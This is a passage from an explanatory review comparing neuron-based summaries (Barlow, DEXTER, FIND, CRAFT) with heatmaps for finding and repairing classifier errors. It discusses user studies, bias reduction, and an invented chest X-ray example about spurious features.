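The second group was 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, who each spent an hour with Barlow. They were asked to imagine that their team was about to release a classifier, and each inspected the failure rules for two sets of images, along with error rates, sample images and pictures of the neurons. All 14 could describe the features for at least one set, and 10 could do so for both. Singla and colleagues had chosen the first set from five whose features the crowd workers found easy, so the first result was nearly guaranteed. The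 second set was chosen at random and gives a better idea of ordinary use. Because only 14 people took part, the true success rate for similar practitioners could be anywhere from 42% to 92%. Some of those who struggled were shown a neuron that responded to two things, such as sky and wires. Others could not see how an image's appearance related to the neuron's activation, and wanted more examples.

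The practitioners' comments were often specific. One noticed that a neuron important for seat belts seemed to detect hair. Another suspected that the model recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or on clean backgrounds. They most often proposed collecting more data. In a private survey, they were enthusiastic about the tool.

Nobody retrained a model on the suggested data, so we don't know whether the practitioners' proposals would have reduced the errors. No second group spent the same hour looking through misclassified photographs without Barlow, and experienced people might have spotted the clean backgrounds that way too. Since Barlow's rules describe errors instead of predicting them, the right test would have been a trial of which repairs work better, not a test like the X-ray study.

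DEXTER's user study is weaker evidence about errors, because it compared ways of picturing a neuron and did not involve finding mistakes. Carnemolla and colleagues showed each of 100 crowd workers 15 generated images, some from DEXTER and some from DiffExplainer. Beside each was a real photograph with a heatmap of the area that activated the neuron. The workers chose what the generated image and the highlighted area had in common. They more often chose a shared meaning or context for DEXTER's images, and a shared colour, shape or texture for DiffExplainer's. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER. An earlier study, in *Diffexplainer* (2024), has the same limitation. It found that 100 computer-science students preferred DiffExplainer's images to the kind of altered image that Barlow uses.

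The same workers rated DEXTER's four reports on the age classifiers about four out of five on average. However, the question named the bias that was present and asked whether the report identified it. The report on the biased network's younger class got the highest rating, 4.20, even though it gave more prominence to biases that nobody had planted. People who already know the answer can find it in a report that would have misled others. The workers probably did not read the reports closely, since they took about ten minutes on average for the 15 images and four reports, including writing their reasons.

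### Switching off neurons after reading word clouds

FIND is a tool that lets people act on what they have read and then measures the result. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, used small convolutional networks that classify texts and have 30 neurons in the penultimate layer. For each neuron, FIND makes a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activate it most. Ten crowd workers look at the cloud and say which class it fits, if any. If the majority does not choose the class that the neuron's weights support, FIND switches the neuron off and retrains the final layer:

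$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big)$$

Here $f$ is the list of activations in the penultimate layer, $W$ is the table of weights from those neurons to the classes, and $p$ is the resulting class probabilities. $Q$ is a table of ones, and setting one of its columns to zero removes the corresponding neuron. $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of $W$ and $Q$.

A preliminary experiment tested whether people can judge neurons from word clouds. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ranked the neurons of a restaurant-review classifier by the workers' answers and switched off ten at a time. Accuracy fell most without the ten best-rated neurons and rose slightly without the ten worst. On product reviews, switching off the ten worst lowered accuracy slightly. The ratings therefore reflected how useful the neurons were, although a badly rated neuron could still be somewhat useful.

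The main experiments used classifiers with known faults. One classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies, and often got female surgeons and male nurses wrong. Based on the workers' answers, FIND switched off about 11 of the 30 neurons. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured bias by how much the error rates for men and women differ from the overall rate. This measure fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. Accuracy fell slightly, with F1 (averaged over the classes) going from 0.950 to 0.933 after one annotator reviewed the neurons again more strictly.

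Another classifier had learned to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts partly from the names of the people who wrote them. After about 14 neurons were removed on the basis of the workers' answers, F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. One would expect this if the removed neurons had tracked something specific to the newsgroups, and it is better evidence of the explanations' usefulness than any of the ratings.

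FIND failed on abusive language. The original classifier tended to treat harmless texts about women as abusive, and switching off about 12 neurons made this gender bias worse. Many of the remaining neurons responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. The workers correctly judged these phrases relevant to abuse, so FIND kept the neurons. A single annotator then removed every neuron whose word cloud contained gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced the bias on nearly every measure but lowered F1 on the original dataset by four percentage points. Even with a good description, a neuron that responds to two things is difficult to repair by switching it off.

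FIND has other limits. People can read the word clouds for thirty neurons, but BERT, a standard language model of the time, has 768 neurons in the corresponding layer. Results were also less promising for recurrent networks, whose neurons the word clouds may not have described accurately. The bias and transfer experiments did not include a run that switched off the same number of neurons at random, so some of the gain on the web pages could have come from having fewer neurons with which to overfit.

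Per-input explanations have also helped people repair a classifier for this task. Ribeiro and colleagues, who collected the web pages that FIND used, showed people LIME explanations of single predictions and asked them which words to remove from the training data. Their classifier was a different, simpler kind, so we cannot tell from the two sets of results which explanation worked better. FIND has the advantage that people need to judge each neuron only once, however many texts it affects.

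### Have the two kinds faced the same test?

The studies differ so much in what they count as success that their results cannot simply be set against each other:

| Study | Explanation | Who used it | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues | heatmaps | a monitor | telling wrong reports from correct ones |
| Adebayo and colleagues | heatmaps, TCAV, training images | 200 people | rejecting a model with a planted shortcut |
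| Cardozo and colleagues | heatmaps, concepts, training images | a trained classifier | recognising models with a planted shortcut |
| Singla and colleagues | Barlow's neurons and rules | 312 workers, 14 practitioners | describing neurons, proposing repairs, satisfaction |
| Carnemolla and colleagues | DEXTER's images and reports | 100 workers | similarity to a heatmap, ratings |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | word clouds for neurons | ten workers per question | accuracy and bias after repair |

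Heatmaps were tested on a hard task and mostly failed. Barlow and DEXTER were tested on easier tasks, in which people had to understand or approve of an explanation. The crowd workers in the Barlow study liked heatmaps, so heatmaps would probably have looked good too if researchers had judged them only by whether people liked them.

Approval is a particularly poor guide because people tend to trust an explanation that agrees with them. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of heatmaps for language models, cites evidence that explanations supporting people's judgement reassured them, whether or not the judgement was correct. The researchers noticed that they, too, had thought well of a heatmap when it highlighted the words they would have chosen. A neuron called "hair" that matters for seat belts could be convincing for the same reason.

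The tasks also differ in whether the user has the right answers. The X-ray monitor had to judge each new case without them. Barlow starts from hundreds of labelled images, so the errors are already known and the tool only has to describe where they are concentrated. This is a much easier problem, and often the relevant one for an engineer who has labels. A hospital without labels has to find the errors first, and nobody has shown that Barlow's rules would still identify them there.

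The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from a method that sits between the two. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, cut images into crops, record the hidden activations of each crop, and look for a small set of concepts from which the activations can be rebuilt:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - U W^\top\|^2$$

Each row of $A$ contains the activations for one crop. Each column of $W$ is a concept, defined as a mixture of neurons. The entries of $U$ are the amounts of each concept in each crop. CRAFT estimates how much each concept matters for the class and shows the crops that contain the most of it. For a given image, it also draws a separate heatmap for each concept.

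Fel and colleagues compared CRAFT with ordinary heatmap methods on a benchmark in which people study a few images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predict the model's output on new images. This comes closer to finding errors than rating explanations does, because a person who can predict the model's output can tell when it will be wrong. CRAFT did significantly better in two of the three scenarios. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, an earlier user study by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), found that heatmaps helped people learn some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

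CRAFT's success doesn't show that summaries help on their own, since its users also received heatmaps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the experiment in which people see only the concepts, without heatmaps for individual images. Predicting a model's output also differs somewhat from catching its mistakes, because a person can score well by learning how the model handles ordinary images.

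No published experiment appears to have given heatmaps to one group and a neuron-based summary to another, then counted the errors each group found. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant a failure in a model, give both groups the same amount of time, and ask them to predict which new images the model will get wrong. A third group should get only a sample of the model's mistakes, because inspecting images without explanations can work better than using them. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) found that explanations such as Grad-CAM were worse than manual auditing at estimating how biased a model was, although checking the heatmaps took about as much work as labelling the images. Neuron summaries could also turn out to be worse than manual auditing.

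### Using a summary and a heatmap together

Heatmaps and neuron summaries can also complement each other. An ordinary heatmap shows where the evidence was in one image but not what the network detected there, and a neuron summary can add that information. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) combines the two by splitting one heatmap into a separate map for each important neuron and showing each map next to other images that the neuron responds to. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. The separate maps showed that the network had relied most on the dotted pattern of the plumage.

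Fel and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap highlighted an area of the picture but didn't explain the mistake. CRAFT's summary of the class "shovel" included the concepts of dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. Its maps of this photograph located the dirt concept on the lunar ground and the ski-trousers concept on the astronaut's legs.

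Heatmaps can also test whether a neuron's summary is accurate. For Salient ImageNet, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi first had workers decide from a few images whether a neuron was spurious for a class. Workers then viewed 15 heatmaps for each neuron, made from other images of the class, and marked any that highlighted something different from the rest. A description that fits the top five images but not the other heatmaps fails this check.

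An invented medical example shows how the steps could be used together. A classifier detects collapsed lungs, and a hospital has 200 labelled X-rays of patients who have one. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drainage tube, and one of the classifier's neurons responds to the tube.

| "Drain" neuron | X-rays | Missed | Miss rate | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 120 | 12 | 10% | 23% |
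| Inactive | 80 | 40 | 50% | 77% |
| All | 200 | 52 | 26% | 100% |

The model misses half of the patients without a visible drain, who are still waiting for treatment. As with the missing water in the boat example, no heatmap of a missed X-ray could show this. Heatmaps of correctly classified X-rays are more useful. If they highlight the drain instead of the edge of the lung, the model may be detecting the treatment. Anatomical enrichment would not reveal this problem, since the drain lies inside the chest.

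This still doesn't show that the model relies on the drain. Untreated collapses may also be smaller and harder to see, and the heatmaps of Adebayo and colleagues often highlighted a tag that the model did not use. The hospital could settle the question with a test like the one for purse buckles, by digitally removing the drain from X-rays that the model got right and counting how many it then misses.
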